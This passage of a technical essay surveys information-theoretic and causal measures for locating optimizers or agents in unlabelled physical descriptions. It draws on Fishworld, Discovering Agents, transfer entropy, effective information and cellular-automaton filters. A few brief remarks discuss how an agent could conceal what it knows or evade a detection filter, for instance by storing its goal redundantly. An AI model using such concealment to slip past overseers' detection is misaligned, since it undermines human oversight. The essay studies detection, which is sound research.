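Greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if adding a part never lowers the score and returns diminish, meaning that a part adds less to a large region than to a smaller one inside it. If the limit is k parts, adding all k members of the best region to the current one would close the gap between their scores. Because returns diminish, the members' separate contributions add up to at least that gap, so at least one member would close 1/k or more of it. Greedy search picks a part that adds at least as much. After k steps,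 the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original. This bound is 33% for five parts and never exceeds 37%.

The sensor problem doesn't quite meet the first condition. Mutual information between the chosen places and the rest rises at first but falls to zero once every place has a sensor, because there is nothing left to predict. Krause and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds, apart from a small error, if the sensors are slightly noisy and the grid of candidate places is fine enough. This problem disappears when the goal is to predict the future rather than the rest of the building.

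Diminishing returns are harder to guarantee. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) proves that information has diminishing returns if the observed variables are independent given the thing they are about. It also proves that no fast method can guarantee more than 63% of the maximum unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Thermometers with unrelated errors satisfy the independence condition, but their readings are effects of the temperature. The parts of a time slice are causes of the future, and independent causes usually become dependent once their joint effect is known. Krause and Guestrin's counterexample to diminishing returns has the same structure as the lamp with two switches, where either switch alone gives 0 bits about the lamp and both together give 1.

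An optimizer that responds to its surroundings creates this structure. Suppose the controller in the four-state example has chosen its action, written it down and erased its goal. The slice now contains the matter E, the planned action A and the volcano V. The matter and the action each give 0 bits about the future on their own, because each is compatible with every result, but together they give 1.98 bits. A greedy search for a two-part region starts with the volcano, the only part with a positive score, and then gains nothing by adding either of the others. It ends with 0.081 bits, about 4% of what the best pair would give.

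One could start from pairs of parts instead of single parts, since a slice with 100 parts has only 4,950 pairs. But an optimizer can combine any number of parts. Armstrong imagines an AI that chooses its actions by running the positions of all the atoms in the solar system through a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recognition. Every atom then becomes very important, though knowing its position helps a forecaster only if the forecaster also knows all the others. Armstrong replies that the atoms are important only because the agent is there, so one should recalculate their importance in a world without it. This works for restricting an AI that has already been identified, but someone still searching for the agent doesn't know what to remove.

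Greedy search is no safer for a judge that wants better decisions. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that the decision-theoretic value of information can lack diminishing returns even in very simple models, because it may take several observations to change someone's decision. The judge that can escape the ash at a cost of 1 should move only if the chance of an eruption is above 10%. Suppose there are two independent alarms, each five times as likely to sound before an eruption as otherwise. If one sounds, the chance rises from 1% to about 5% and the judge stays. If both sound, it rises to about 20% and the judge moves. Either alarm alone is worthless to this judge, so a greedy search has no basis for choosing the first one.

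### Information in other agents' actions

If the parts of optimizers were unusually informative, a search for informative regions would tend to find optimizers. The computer scientists Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani have argued that they are, at least for observers with the same goal. An agent pursuing a goal has to find information relevant to that goal and act on it, so its actions carry that information even if it doesn't intend to communicate. They call this digested information. *Empowerment* (2013) attributes the concentration of information in actions to an agent having far fewer possible actions than its environment has possible states.

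Salge's *Information-Theoretic Models of Social Interaction* gives the example of someone who wants to donate to the winner of an election before the votes are in. They could ask every voter, but each answer would provide very little information about the result. If another donor with the same aim has already done the research, a single observation of where that donor's money went could provide all the information they need.

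Salge and Polani tested the idea in a simulation called Fishworld, in which an agent searches for the one cell containing food on a square grid that wraps around at the edges. The agent sees every cell within two steps of its own, moves one cell per turn, and keeps track of how likely each cell is to hold the food. It always makes the move it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about where the food is, a strategy called infotaxis. On a grid of 25 by 25 cells, it finds the food in about 76 turns on average. An agent that moves at random takes about 450, and the best possible searcher would take 57.6.

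Salge then measured how much an onlooker would learn about the food's location from the agent's latest move. Over 100,000 runs on a 20 by 20 grid, the move revealed 0.130 bits out of a total uncertainty of 8.64 bits. Looking into one randomly chosen cell reveals 0.025 bits. Per bit of capacity, which adjusts for a move having four possible values and a cell only two, the move is still about two and a half times as informative.

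This advantage depends on how one measures size, as it did for the volcano. A cell is almost always empty, so its content has an entropy of only 0.025 bits, all of which is information about the food. The cell is therefore far more informative than the move per bit of entropy. Salge accepts that describing the environment differently could remove the advantage, and that an observer with different prior knowledge would get different values.

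A random walker poses a bigger problem for finding optimizers this way, because it scored 0.125 bits, almost as much as the agent that was searching. It scored this high because a run ends as soon as the agent sees the food, so an agent that is still moving can't have had food in view just before. Its position alone is therefore evidence about where the food is. Salge calculated separately how much an onlooker learns from the position and how much the move adds.

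| Source of information about the food | Searching agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.045 bits | 0.113 bits |
| Move, for someone who knows the position | 0.084 bits | 0.012 bits |
| Both together | 0.130 bits | 0.125 bits |

The move itself is seven times as informative when the agent is searching. But an onlooker can see this only by knowing which variable is the agent's action and which is its position, and someone looking for optimizers with only a physical description of the system doesn't know that yet.

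When Salge let agents see further, or plan up to four moves ahead instead of one, they found the food sooner and their moves revealed more about where it was. The improvement from planning was much smaller, but it matters more because those agents saw no further and only made better use of what they saw. An agent that wants to conceal what it knows can choose the least revealing of several equally good strategies, but to reveal any less it has to perform worse.

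All of these figures measure information about where the food is now, not about the future. In the four-state example, the controller's action equals the gap between the goal and the matter, so it gives 2 bits about that gap, but it gives 0 bits about the outcome. The onlooker must also share the agent's aim for the agent's moves to be useful, since a food seeker's moves would be of little use to someone looking for a mate.

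Agents that share an aim can benefit from watching one another. In a further experiment on the larger grid, Salge and Polani let each agent see the latest moves of any others within its range and use them to update its beliefs about the food. With ten agents, the average search took about 65 turns instead of 76. With 95, it took 48.9, faster than any agent could manage alone. Salge explains in *Digested Information, a Non-Semantic Motivation for Agent-Agent Interaction* that the agents' memories let them carry information to places where it would otherwise be unavailable.

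With more than about 95 agents, however, searches became slower again. One explanation the two researchers considered is that each agent treated the others as independent sources of evidence, although they were all influencing one another, so the effect of one misleading move could spread. Salge and Polani (2014), in *Don't Believe Everything You Hear*, later found that learning from others can cause cascades that sustain false beliefs throughout a population, and that agents can limit the damage by observing one another less often.

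## Knowing a region against changing it: measures of causal influence

A forecaster who can only read a time slice gets the same top score, 1.98 bits, from the turntable with a controller and from the turntable that nobody is turning. Someone who can push the table can soon tell them apart. Armstrong's criterion allows both reading and pushing, but the two can rank the same region very differently.

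### Records and symptoms

A falling barometer is worth knowing about because it helps predict a storm, but pushing the needle back up would not prevent the storm.

The four-state example can also include something that, like a barometer, predicts the future without affecting it. Suppose the controller prints its goal when someone switches it on, and the printout is left in a drawer. The printout gives 1.98 bits about the future, the same as the goal in the controller's memory. Changing the number on the printout has no effect, because the controller never reads it. A judge that can only send a message has no reason to prefer the memory to the printout, so it might choose to copy the printout.

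A full physical description contains records of other regions almost everywhere. Light from a street leaves minute traces on the stones it falls on, so each stone carries some information about who walked past. A camera that films a laboratory around the clock collects far more bits about it than an inspector who visits once a week, but only the inspector can act on what she sees. A chart of a coastline contains the same information whether or not a captain ever steers by it. A search for optimizers that uses mutual information alone will therefore find many objects, such as stones and cameras, that record a region without acting on it.

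Records are still useful clues. If a region predicts the future but changing the region doesn't change the future, then, barring coincidence, the two have a common cause, which a searcher can look for in an earlier slice.

### Influence without correlation

By contrast, knowing only the controller's action A gives 0 bits about the future, but making the controller turn the table three times instead of two changes where the table ends up, unless the volcano erupts.

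*A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) gives an example structured like the lamp with two switches. A general splits a one-bit message between two lieutenants so that neither can leak it alone, but either can still change it by flipping his bit.

The best-known version is "Friedman's thermostat", named after the economist Milton Friedman, who compared a central bank's control of the money supply to a thermostat. A perfect thermostat makes the furnace burn more fuel on cold days and less on mild ones, so the indoor temperature never changes. Someone who sees only the records would conclude that fuel use and the weather are correlated and that neither affects the indoor temperature. An engineer would know that both affect it and that their effects cancel exactly, as *Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories* (2021)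 explains.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller of this kind. It tries to hold a quantity P at a reference value R by adjusting its output O, while a random disturbance D pushes P around:

dO/dt = k(R − P), P = O + D.

The output and P affect each other directly, but over 1,000 simulated seconds their correlation was 0.002. The correlation between the output and the disturbance, which are linked only through P, was −0.999. When Kennaway let the reference value R vary as well, R's correlation with P was 0.998, so the controller's goal was visible in the data. The output's correlation with P rose to 0.718 in that run, because both now followed R. But the output responds only to the error, R − P, and its correlation with that error was −0.002.

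This is a problem for many methods of inferring causes from data, because they assume that a variable which affects another will also correlate with it. The assumption is usually defended on the grounds that it fails only if two influences cancel exactly, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. Kennaway replies that controllers work by cancelling influences. The zero correlations persist when the controller's parameters change and when more data is collected.

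Someone looking for optimizers can use this argument in reverse. If two strong influences keep cancelling each other however the disturbance changes, a controller is a better explanation than luck. A ball in a bowl also resists disturbance, but Kennaway points out that a steady push leaves it off-centre by an amount proportional to the push. The simulated controller brings P all the way back. However, cruder controllers also leave an error, and an observer has to know that the influences exist before noticing that they cancel.

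### Why the volcano wins on change

The simplest measure of a region's causal influence is the probability that changing its state would change the future. Switching the eruption on or off always does, so the volcano scores 1. Changing the goal changes the future only if the volcano stays quiet, so the goal scores 0.99. The volcano scores slightly higher, although the goal carried more than 24 times as many bits. The matter scores 0 if someone turns it before the controller takes its reading, because the controller compensates.

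But an intervention can change the future a lot without improving it much. The judge that gets 10 for state 2 expects 2.475 if it does nothing. Setting the goal to 2 raises this to 9.9, while keeping the volcano quiet raises it only to 2.5, since the volcano would almost certainly have stayed quiet anyway. For the judge that dislikes ash, preventing an eruption is worth 0.1 and changing the goal is worth nothing. Only a judge that wanted ash would gain much by intervening on the volcano, because it could set off an eruption.

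The simple change score also flags far too much, because intervening on almost any variable will change the distribution of outcomes. *Discovering Agents* makes this point about Alex Flint's earlier definition of optimizing systems. So one needs to know how strong an influence is, which can be measured in bits in several ways.

### Measuring influence in bits

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, wanted a measure that has a direction, unlike mutual information, and that ignores what two systems share because of their history. His transfer entropy from X to Y is

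T(X→Y) = I(past of X; next state of Y | past of Y),

the number of bits that X's past adds for someone who already knows Y's past. He applied it to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnea. Mutual information was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was higher from heart to breath over a wide range of scales. He added that both could be responding to some common trigger.

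In the four-state example, the transfer entropy from the action to the matter is 1.98 bits, because the action determines the outcome once the table's starting position is known. This improves on mutual information, which gave 0, but the transfer entropy from the printout in the drawer is also 1.98 bits. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) notes that transfer entropy is still a measure of observed, though conditional, correlation. *Information Flows?* (2015) adds the objection that it attributes influence to a source even when that influence cannot be localized to the source. The action's 1.98 bits are an example, since they exist only in the combination of action and starting position.

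Transfer entropy can also miss influence completely. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) describes two components that copy each other's state at every step. One starts at 0 and the other at 1, so both alternate forever. The transfer entropy is 0 because each component's own past predicts its next state, even though that state comes entirely from the other component. An observer would see exactly the same sequence if each component ignored the other and inverted its own state, so no measure that relies on observation alone can tell the two systems apart.

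Ay and Polani therefore define information flow using interventions:

I(X→F) = Σ p(x) Σ p(f | do(x)) log₂ [p(f | do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(f | do(x′))].

The flow from X to F is the mutual information between them when someone sets X from outside, giving each value the same frequency it has naturally. One can also hold other variables fixed by intervention. With each component's own past held fixed, the flow is 1 bit if the components copy each other and 0 if each inverts itself.

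The printout now scores 0, as it should, but the action also scores 0 if nothing else is held fixed. The table's starting position is random, so forcing the controller to make two quarter turns still leaves the table equally likely to end up in any position. If the starting position is held fixed, the flow from the action is 1.98 bits.

Holding variables fixed also exposes compensation. The flow from the matter to the future is 0 when the controller is free to respond, but 1.98 when the action is held fixed, because the controller can no longer cancel the starting position. On the unattended turntable, the flow is 1.98 in both cases. Someone looking for an optimizer could hold each part of a system fixed in turn and see which part, when fixed, lets disturbances through. This comes closer to locating an optimizer than ranking regions by influence does, although it would also pick out a spring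 that absorbs shocks.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, consider it a fault that information flow can be 0 when one variable plainly acts on another. They measure the strength of an arrow in a causal diagram by cutting it. The variable at the receiving end then gets a random value with the usual frequencies instead of the real one. If P is the original distribution and P′ the distribution after the cut, the causal strength is

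Σ P log₂ (P / P′).

Their example is a vaccine that works less well in old people, who are also more likely to ask for it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination choice to infection means handing out the same number of doses at random. Causal strength then measures how much each person's chance of infection, given their age and choice, differs from what it would be if doses were handed out that way.

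In the four-state example, the arrow from the action to the future has a strength of 1.98 bits. The matter has two arrows, one to the future (1.98 bits) and one to the controller that reads it (2 bits). Cutting both gives 3.98 bits, the highest score of any region, even though there is no value in knowing or changing the matter. Causal strength measures each connection separately, so it doesn't capture that the two paths cancel. But strong arrows out of a region with no net effect are a sign of compensation.

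However, the numbers don't show which of the two paths compensates for the other. Since F = E + A, one could equally say that the table's starting position cancels the motor.

### Which interventions to count

The measures so far give the volcano a score of 0.081 bits because they use its natural eruption rate. Effective information, which *Consilience in Causation* credits to Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns, does not depend on that rate. The procedure in *An information integration theory of consciousness* is to replace the source with random noise that makes all its states equally likely, then measure how much information the effects contain about it. Forcing the volcano on or off with equal odds raises its score from 0.081 bits to 1 bit.

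| Measure | Goal | Printout of goal | Matter | Action | Volcano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the future | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Chance that a change alters the future | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Transfer entropy to the matter | 1.98 | 1.98 | – | 1.98 | 0.081 |
| Information flow, nothing else held fixed | 1.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Causal strength of the arrows leading to the future | 2 | 0 | 3.98 | 1.98 | 0.081 |
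| Effective information | 1.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These scores come from replacing one region at a time. If all the regions take random values at once, the volcano erupts half the time and the goal's score drops to 1 bit, the same as the volcano's.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the influence a variable actually has from the influence it could have. They prefer to measure actual influence, partly because it is hard to estimate the effects of values that hardly ever occur. For someone looking for dangers, potential influence may be the better choice, since a switch that nobody has touched in years can still matter. But a measure of potential influence also counts every dormant hazard in full, however unlikely it is to be triggered.

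Making all states equally likely also makes the score depend on how one lists the states. Suppose the description distinguishes eruptions from three vents, all of which produce ash. The volcano then has four states, three of them eruptions, and its effective information falls from 1 bit to 0.81, though nothing about the volcano has changed. One solution is to use the odds that give the highest score. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) calls this highest score the causal capacity of a system, by analogy with the capacity of a communication channel. The volcano's causal capacity is 1 bit however many vents the description lists.

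The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses effective information to compare descriptions of a system at different scales. It equals

log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy),

where n is the number of states. Determinism is 1 when each state leads to one definite result. Degeneracy is 1 when all states lead to the same result.

For a controller with a fixed goal and no volcano nearby, determinism and degeneracy are both 1, because every starting position of the table leads to the same end. The effective information from the matter to the future is therefore 0, compared with 2 bits for an unattended table. The better an optimizer works, the less effective information there is from its surroundings to the outcome. A bathtub drain has the same effect on water, so low effective information doesn't identify an optimizer either.

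Critics objected to the equal odds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that with the natural odds, effective information equals mutual information, which is never higher for a coarse description than for a detailed one. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) concedes this but reports that other measures of causation still favour coarse descriptions under natural odds. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, therefore starts from two simpler quantities instead of effective information. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given the cause, and its necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect without the cause. Hoel averages each over the system, adds the two averages and subtracts 1. He still recommends equal odds, but his results no longer require them.

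For single facts in the four-state example, this sum is 1 for an eruption and ash, 0.99 for a goal of 2 and a future of 2, and 0 for matter that starts in state 2 and a future of 2. The simple change test gives the same numbers, as does Armstrong's score for a judge that gets 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. Hoel's revision therefore removes the dependence on how often volcanoes erupt, and the volcano again scores highest.

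Hoel wants to find the right level of description. In one of his systems with eight states, the score is 0.66, but four of the states behave identically, and merging them raises it to 1. This would be a useful way to decide how finely to describe a time slice, but Hoel notes that merging gains nothing if every state leads with certainty to its own unique successor, as in a complete description of a system with deterministic, reversible laws. He answers that models in science are rarely like this, and that in a model of the whole universe, nobody is left outside to intervene, although Armstrong's judge is hypothetically outside it.

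### Systems that would adapt

All of these measures rank influence without considering its purpose. *Discovering Agents* takes purpose into account by counting a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

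The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%, so the mouse goes right. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to notice, it will go left. It will also go left if the ice gets so bad that it usually slips the wrong way.

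To represent this, the paper gives each ordinary variable a second, "mechanism" variable for the rule it follows. For the mouse's choice this is its policy, for its position the iciness of the floor, and for getting the cheese the odds of where the cheese is. The procedure then has two stages:

1. Hold all variables but two fixed, vary one of them, and see whether the other responds. Repeating this for every pair shows, among other things, that the mouse's policy responds to the ice and to the placement of the cheese.
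2. Cut connections to find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adapting to the ice, so position is only a means. It still adapts to the placement of the cheese when nothing further depends on the cheese, but stops if its choice has no effect on anything. The cheese is therefore the goal and the choice is the decision.

Given a list of variables, this method locates an agent by identifying the ones where the agent makes decisions and the ones it cares about. The volcano gets neither label because magma doesn't adjust to what an eruption would destroy.

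But the controller in the four-state example is not an agent by this definition either. If someone rewires the motor so that it turns the table the wrong way, the controller still sends G − E, and the table ends up at 2E − G, which is the goal only half the time. A controller that learned about the rewiring would send E − G and succeed every time. On the original turntable, the fixed controller and the learning one score the same on every measure in the table above, but only the learning one is an agent by this definition.

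By the paper's reasoning, the fixed controller is like the thermostat, which qualifies as an agent only together with its designers. The paper says the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The policy stops adapting once training ends, so the agent is the training process rather than the finished program. By this reasoning, a spinal reflex inherits its agency from evolution. The paper presents this as an insight about where simple agents get their goal-directedness, and it may well be right. But identifying the training process as the agent doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether the program now running on a server is dangerous.

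The definition is better at separating influence that a system seeks from influence that it merely has, a distinction that none of the measures in bits makes. The paper considers a recommender system that tries to maximise predicted clicks, using a model of its users built from past data. Its recommendations may change users' opinions. If the system would recommend different things when those opinions responded differently, then it is influencing them in a goal-directed way, even if nobody designed it to.

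The procedure is also hard to carry out. The paper proves that it gives the right answer if, among other conditions, every agent responds optimally to every change and the experimenter can set any rule however they like. In its simplest form, the procedure may have to try every combination of values for the variables it holds fixed. With 100 two-valued variables, that is 2⁹⁸ combinations for each pair, though the paper mentions that faster methods exist. The procedure also needs a system that can run many times, so that the mouse can learn about each change, whereas Armstrong's judge gets a single time slice.

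Somebody must also choose the variables beforehand. If the list omits an agent's actual goal, the procedure will label the causes of that goal as the goal. If it omits a decision, the procedure will label the effects of that decision as decisions. In one learning system, an "actor" chooses actions using the reward predictions of a "critic". The procedure finds two agents in this system, but a coarser description of the same system shows one. When a human and a robot share a goal, the procedure wrongly reports them as a single agent.

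*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which was inspired by this work, objects to the mechanism variables because the mouse example contains an agent with them and no agent without them, although the causal model is essentially the same. It uses ordinary causal diagrams instead, and replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous score based on how well assuming a goal predicts the system's behaviour. A graded score suits cases like the thermostat, which few people would class with either a rock or a mouse. But relying on predictive success has a weakness that *Discovering Agents* had already pointed out in an earlier definition based on compressing a system's behaviour. If one looks only at what a system actually does, one can't distinguish the rock that happens to fit the pipe from a valve.

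## Trying the measures on simulated worlds

The parts of the four-state example are already labelled as goal, matter, controller and volcano. Someone with only an unlabelled physical description would have to compute a measure at every point and look for values that stand out. Researchers have tried this mainly on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at once by the same local rule. In some of them, patterns called gliders travel across a regular background, although the rule refers only to single cells and their neighbours.

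The simplest kind, elementary cellular automata, are rows of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules, known by number. Drawing each new row below the last makes gliders appear as diagonal streaks, so it is easy to check whether a measure detects them.

### Sensitivity and complexity

*Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems* (Shalizi, Haslinger et al., 2005) introduces two filters that find such structures without a description of what to look for. One disturbs the system and the other only observes it, so they correspond roughly to the value of change and the value of information.

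The disturbing filter, local sensitivity, measures how far a small change spreads. For a given cell at a given moment, a program replaces the colours of that cell and its near neighbours with the other possible combinations, runs each altered copy forward for a fixed number of steps, and compares it with the original run. At each step, it divides the number of cells that differ by the number the change could have reached. The score is the average of this fraction over steps and combinations, so it lies between 0 and 1. It resembles the simple change score in the four-state example, but measures how much of the future changes instead of whether anything does.

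The filter is meant to find what Shalizi and colleagues call autonomous objects, the structures that most influence the system's future. Damage to anything else should heal quickly. In rules 110 and 54, gliders score high and the background scores low. Altering a glider usually destroys it, shifts it or turns it into a different kind of glider, while a defect in the background soon disappears or stays where it is.

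The user has to choose how many neighbouring cells to disturb and how many steps to wait. Shalizi and colleagues compare choosing the number of cells to adjusting a microscope to the size of the object. A poor choice could hide an optimizer. For example, if a controller stores its goal in three places and follows the majority, changing any one copy has no effect, so a filter that disturbs one copy at a time gives the controller's memory a score of 0.

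Local statistical complexity is the filter that only observes. It considers a point's past light cone, which is everything that could have influenced the point, and its future light cone, which is everything the point could influence. Two pasts are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the future. A group of equivalent pasts is called a causal state, and the complexity of a point in causal state S is

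−log₂ p(S),

the number of bits needed to specify which forecast applies there. Pure noise scores 0, because every past leads to the same forecast, and so does a grid that never changes.

To find the causal states, a program takes the observed pasts in random order and records which futures followed each one. It puts each past into the first existing group whose futures don't differ significantly from that past's, and starts a new group if none matches. For elementary automata, Shalizi and colleagues usually needed to look back only two or three steps.

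If we treat the whole four-state example as one point, it has five causal states, one for each possible future. A slice in which the volcano is about to erupt scores 6.64 bits, and any other slice scores 2.01. The scores are the same on the unattended turntable. Complexity is therefore higher for conditions that are rare and change the forecast, whether or not anything is steering.

The complexity filter picked out gliders in both the rule 110 and rule 54 automata, though the two rules have completely different gliders and backgrounds. In rule 54 it also found tiny gliders that are only shifts in the background pattern and are hard to see. Most collisions between gliders scored even higher than the gliders themselves.

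The complexity and sensitivity filters give different results at boundaries. The filters show that rule 146 consists of domains with wandering walls between them, while rule 22 has no such structure, although both rules look like random speckle. The walls in rule 146 have high complexity because predicting them takes more information than predicting the domains, but they have low sensitivity because what happens inside the domains determines where the walls go.

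Sensitivity and complexity also rank locations differently in a two-dimensional automaton with four colours in a fixed cycle, where a cell advances to the next colour if at least two of its eight neighbours have it. From a random start, rotating spiral waves form and take over the grid. Sensitivity ranks the spiral cores first, the spiral interiors second and the boundaries between spirals last. Complexity ranks the boundaries first, the cores second and the interiors last. The correlation between the two scores was −0.006, compared with 0.014 in rule 110. A judge that can only send a message and a judge that can flip a few bits might therefore look in quite different places.

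The scores are still related. As sensitivity rises, so does the lowest complexity found at that level, because predicting something unstable requires precise knowledge of its past. But high complexity doesn't imply high sensitivity, since something can be hard to predict and very stable.

The spiral cores have high sensitivity and fairly high complexity, and their waves spread over everything in reach, much as an expansionist agent would. But the cells in a core follow the same fixed rule as every other cell. If someone changed the rule so that the waves no longer spread, the core would have no way to switch to a different behavior. The core is therefore not an agent by the standard of *Discovering Agents*, even though both filters rank it above the surrounding spiral.

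The filters also differ in how much computation and data they need. In the four-colour automaton, disturbing a cell together with its eight neighbours means trying 262,143 alternatives for every cell at every moment. Complexity requires only observations, so it is more practical for real data, but it needs enough of them to estimate how common each causal state is.

### Gliders and their collisions

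Transfer entropy is an average over everything that happens in a system. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, calculate it separately for each event:

t = log₂ [p(next state | cell's past, neighbour) / p(next state | cell's past)].

The simulation ran rule 110 on 10,000 cells for 600 steps. When the measure used only one step of each cell's past, the gliders were no clearer than in the raw picture. With six steps, the gliders stood out. The background of rule 110 repeats every seven steps, so six steps are enough to tell where in the cycle a cell is. The measure then no longer counts the background's repetition as information from the neighbours.

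At one point on a glider moving right, the cell's past and its right neighbour gave the actual outcome only a 3.8% chance. The left neighbour, which was already part of the glider, made that outcome certain and so supplied 4.7 bits. A background cell with the same past received about 0.06 bits from its left neighbour, which indicated that no glider was coming. A neighbour can also be misleading. On the same glider, the right neighbour was still part of the background and made the actual outcome less likely, so it supplied about −2 bits.

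When Lizier and colleagues took 16 steps of the past into account, high scores appeared mainly at the gliders' leading edges. Gliders that stay in one place no longer stood out, because their own past is enough to predict them. The measure could miss an optimizer with repetitive behavior for the same reason.

Averages hide most of this. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008), by the same three researchers, reports an average transfer to the right of 0.19 bits in rule 22, which has no visible structure, and 0.07 bits in rule 110, which is full of gliders. The values also depend on the measure. For rule 54, *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* reports an average transfer to the right of 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when the other neighbour is also taken into account. Information flow, the measure based on interventions, is 0.523 bits.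 One reason for such a gap is that background cells can behave like Ay and Polani's two components that copy each other, which had a transfer entropy of 0.

The framework finds collisions by adding up the information that each source separately gives about a cell's next state, which means the information from the cell's own past plus the local transfer from each neighbour. A negative total means that an observer who looked at the sources one by one would be misled. In rule 54, a glider moving right and a glider moving left can meet and form a stationary one. Where they first meet, the sum is −1.09 + 2.02 + 2.02 = 2.95 bits, so the neighbours still outweigh the misleading past. One step later, it is −3.00 + 0.91 + 0.90 = −1.19 bits. As with the lamp and its two switches, an observer has to consider the sources together to predict the next state.

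This measure is less reliable than the one for gliders. It also gives weak negative scores at every second step along gliders that aren't colliding, and it misses a collision in rule 110 in which a stationary glider absorbs a moving one and continues unchanged. Lizier and colleagues call it a heuristic because it counts some information twice.

They also applied these measures to an automaton whose rule, φ_par, was evolved in simulation for the task of turning the whole row black if most cells started black, and white if most started white. Unlike rules 54 and 110, it was selected for steering many starting states to one of two outcomes. Gliders again carried information and collisions combined it, so these profiles don't distinguish the rule evolved for a task from the rules that weren't.

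### Finding boundaries

The filters give each point a score but don't group the points into systems. One way to group them is to look for a Markov blanket, a set of boundary variables that screens off the inside of a system from the outside. Once the state of the boundary is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. An animal's boundary, for example, would include its sense organs and muscles. Real boundaries never screen off the inside completely, so a practical test has to tolerate some remaining mutual information between the two sides.

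A program can search unlabelled recordings for blankets by grouping variables that share a lot of information and then testing whether each group has a blanket. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer, larger groups. Once a group passes, the program sorts its variables into inputs, outputs and internal states. This can work for simple controllers that are mostly independent, but the program tends to put controllers that interact or share resources into a single group.

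Solar panels on separate roofs can also end up in one group. If they all respond to sunlight in the same way, each panel's state predicts the others' states, and the blanket test can confirm the whole set as a single agent. This is reasonable for prediction, since one description covers all the panels. But if someone shades one panel, the others do nothing to compensate, so the panels aren't working together. An observer couldn't learn this from the recording alone if the sun always shone on all of them equally.

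If a controller keeps the same goal throughout a recording, its goal variable has an entropy of 0 and shares no information with any other variable. A search based on mutual information therefore can't identify the goal as part of the controller. In the four-state example, such a search would find the goal only if the recording covered several runs with different goals. Variables that change rarely are also easy to misclassify without a long recording.

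A moving object needs a boundary that moves with it, since a glider consists of different cells from one step to the next. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) assigns each small element of a system to an object, its boundary or the environment, and lets these labels change over time. Its algorithm, which the paper tests on simple systems, estimates the labels and a simplified, large-scale description of how the system behaves. It can therefore follow objects that travel through a fixed medium or exchange matter with their surroundings. A candle flame does both, so a method that can follow such objects should find flames as readily as animals.

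### Patterns that act and perceive

When two gliders collide and one comes out, a filter can highlight all three but can't say whether the survivor is one of the original two. Martin Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, tries to avoid this problem by looking for entities in whole histories instead of in one time slice after another. A candidate entity is a pattern of particular values at particular places and times. For any way of dividing the pattern into parts, one calculates

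log₂ [p(whole pattern) / product of p(each part)].

The pattern is an entity if this number is positive for every division, and the lowest value measures how strongly the pattern holds together. If a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 and never changes, the pattern "1 now and 1 at the next step" has a probability of ½, while the product of its two parts' probabilities is ¼. The pattern therefore scores 1 bit. A pattern made of two unrelated cells scores 0.

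Biehl calculated all the entities in two tiny systems, each with two memory cells over three steps. In one system, the cells never change, and each possible history contains eight entities, each scoring 1 bit and confined to a single cell. In the other, the pair of cells has a 3% chance at each step of changing to a different combination of values. Its entities score between 0.014 and 0.971 bits, and some include both cells or move from one to the other. Both systems also contain entities that exist at the first and third steps but not at the second.

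The thesis then defines action and perception for any chosen set of entities. An entity acts if, in another possible history, an entity in the same place with identical surroundings does something different at the next step. The surroundings then don't determine what the entity does. This definition is very permissive. A memory cell that never changes acts by continuing to hold 1, because its surroundings would have been the same if it had held 0. In the noisy system, some actions are due entirely to chance. Biehl acknowledges that this could mean the definition of either action or entity is too weak.

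Perception is defined by comparing entities that have the same past but different futures, and checking whether the surroundings affect which future occurs. In one example from the noisy system, a pattern has two possible continuations. One has a probability of 99% if the neighbouring cell holds 0 and 1% if it holds 1, so the pattern perceives that cell. However, Biehl's entities can overlap, so several continuations can occur together, and the exact result depends on which ones are compared.

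The search quickly becomes impossible for larger systems. The two small systems have six values per history, and there are 203 ways to divide six values into parts. With 15 values there are about 1.4 billion ways. A seven-by-seven grid running the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, has 147 values over three steps. The straightforward method would need the probability of each of the 2¹⁴⁷ conceivable histories, which would take more than 10²⁹ petabytes to store. Biehl concludes that proofs are more useful than simulations for studying these entities.

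Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, present the same definitions as a step towards treating gliders as agents, and note that a definition of goal-directedness is still missing. They expect such a definition to help exclude random events from agents' actions, though they concede that a random number generator can sometimes help achieve a goal.

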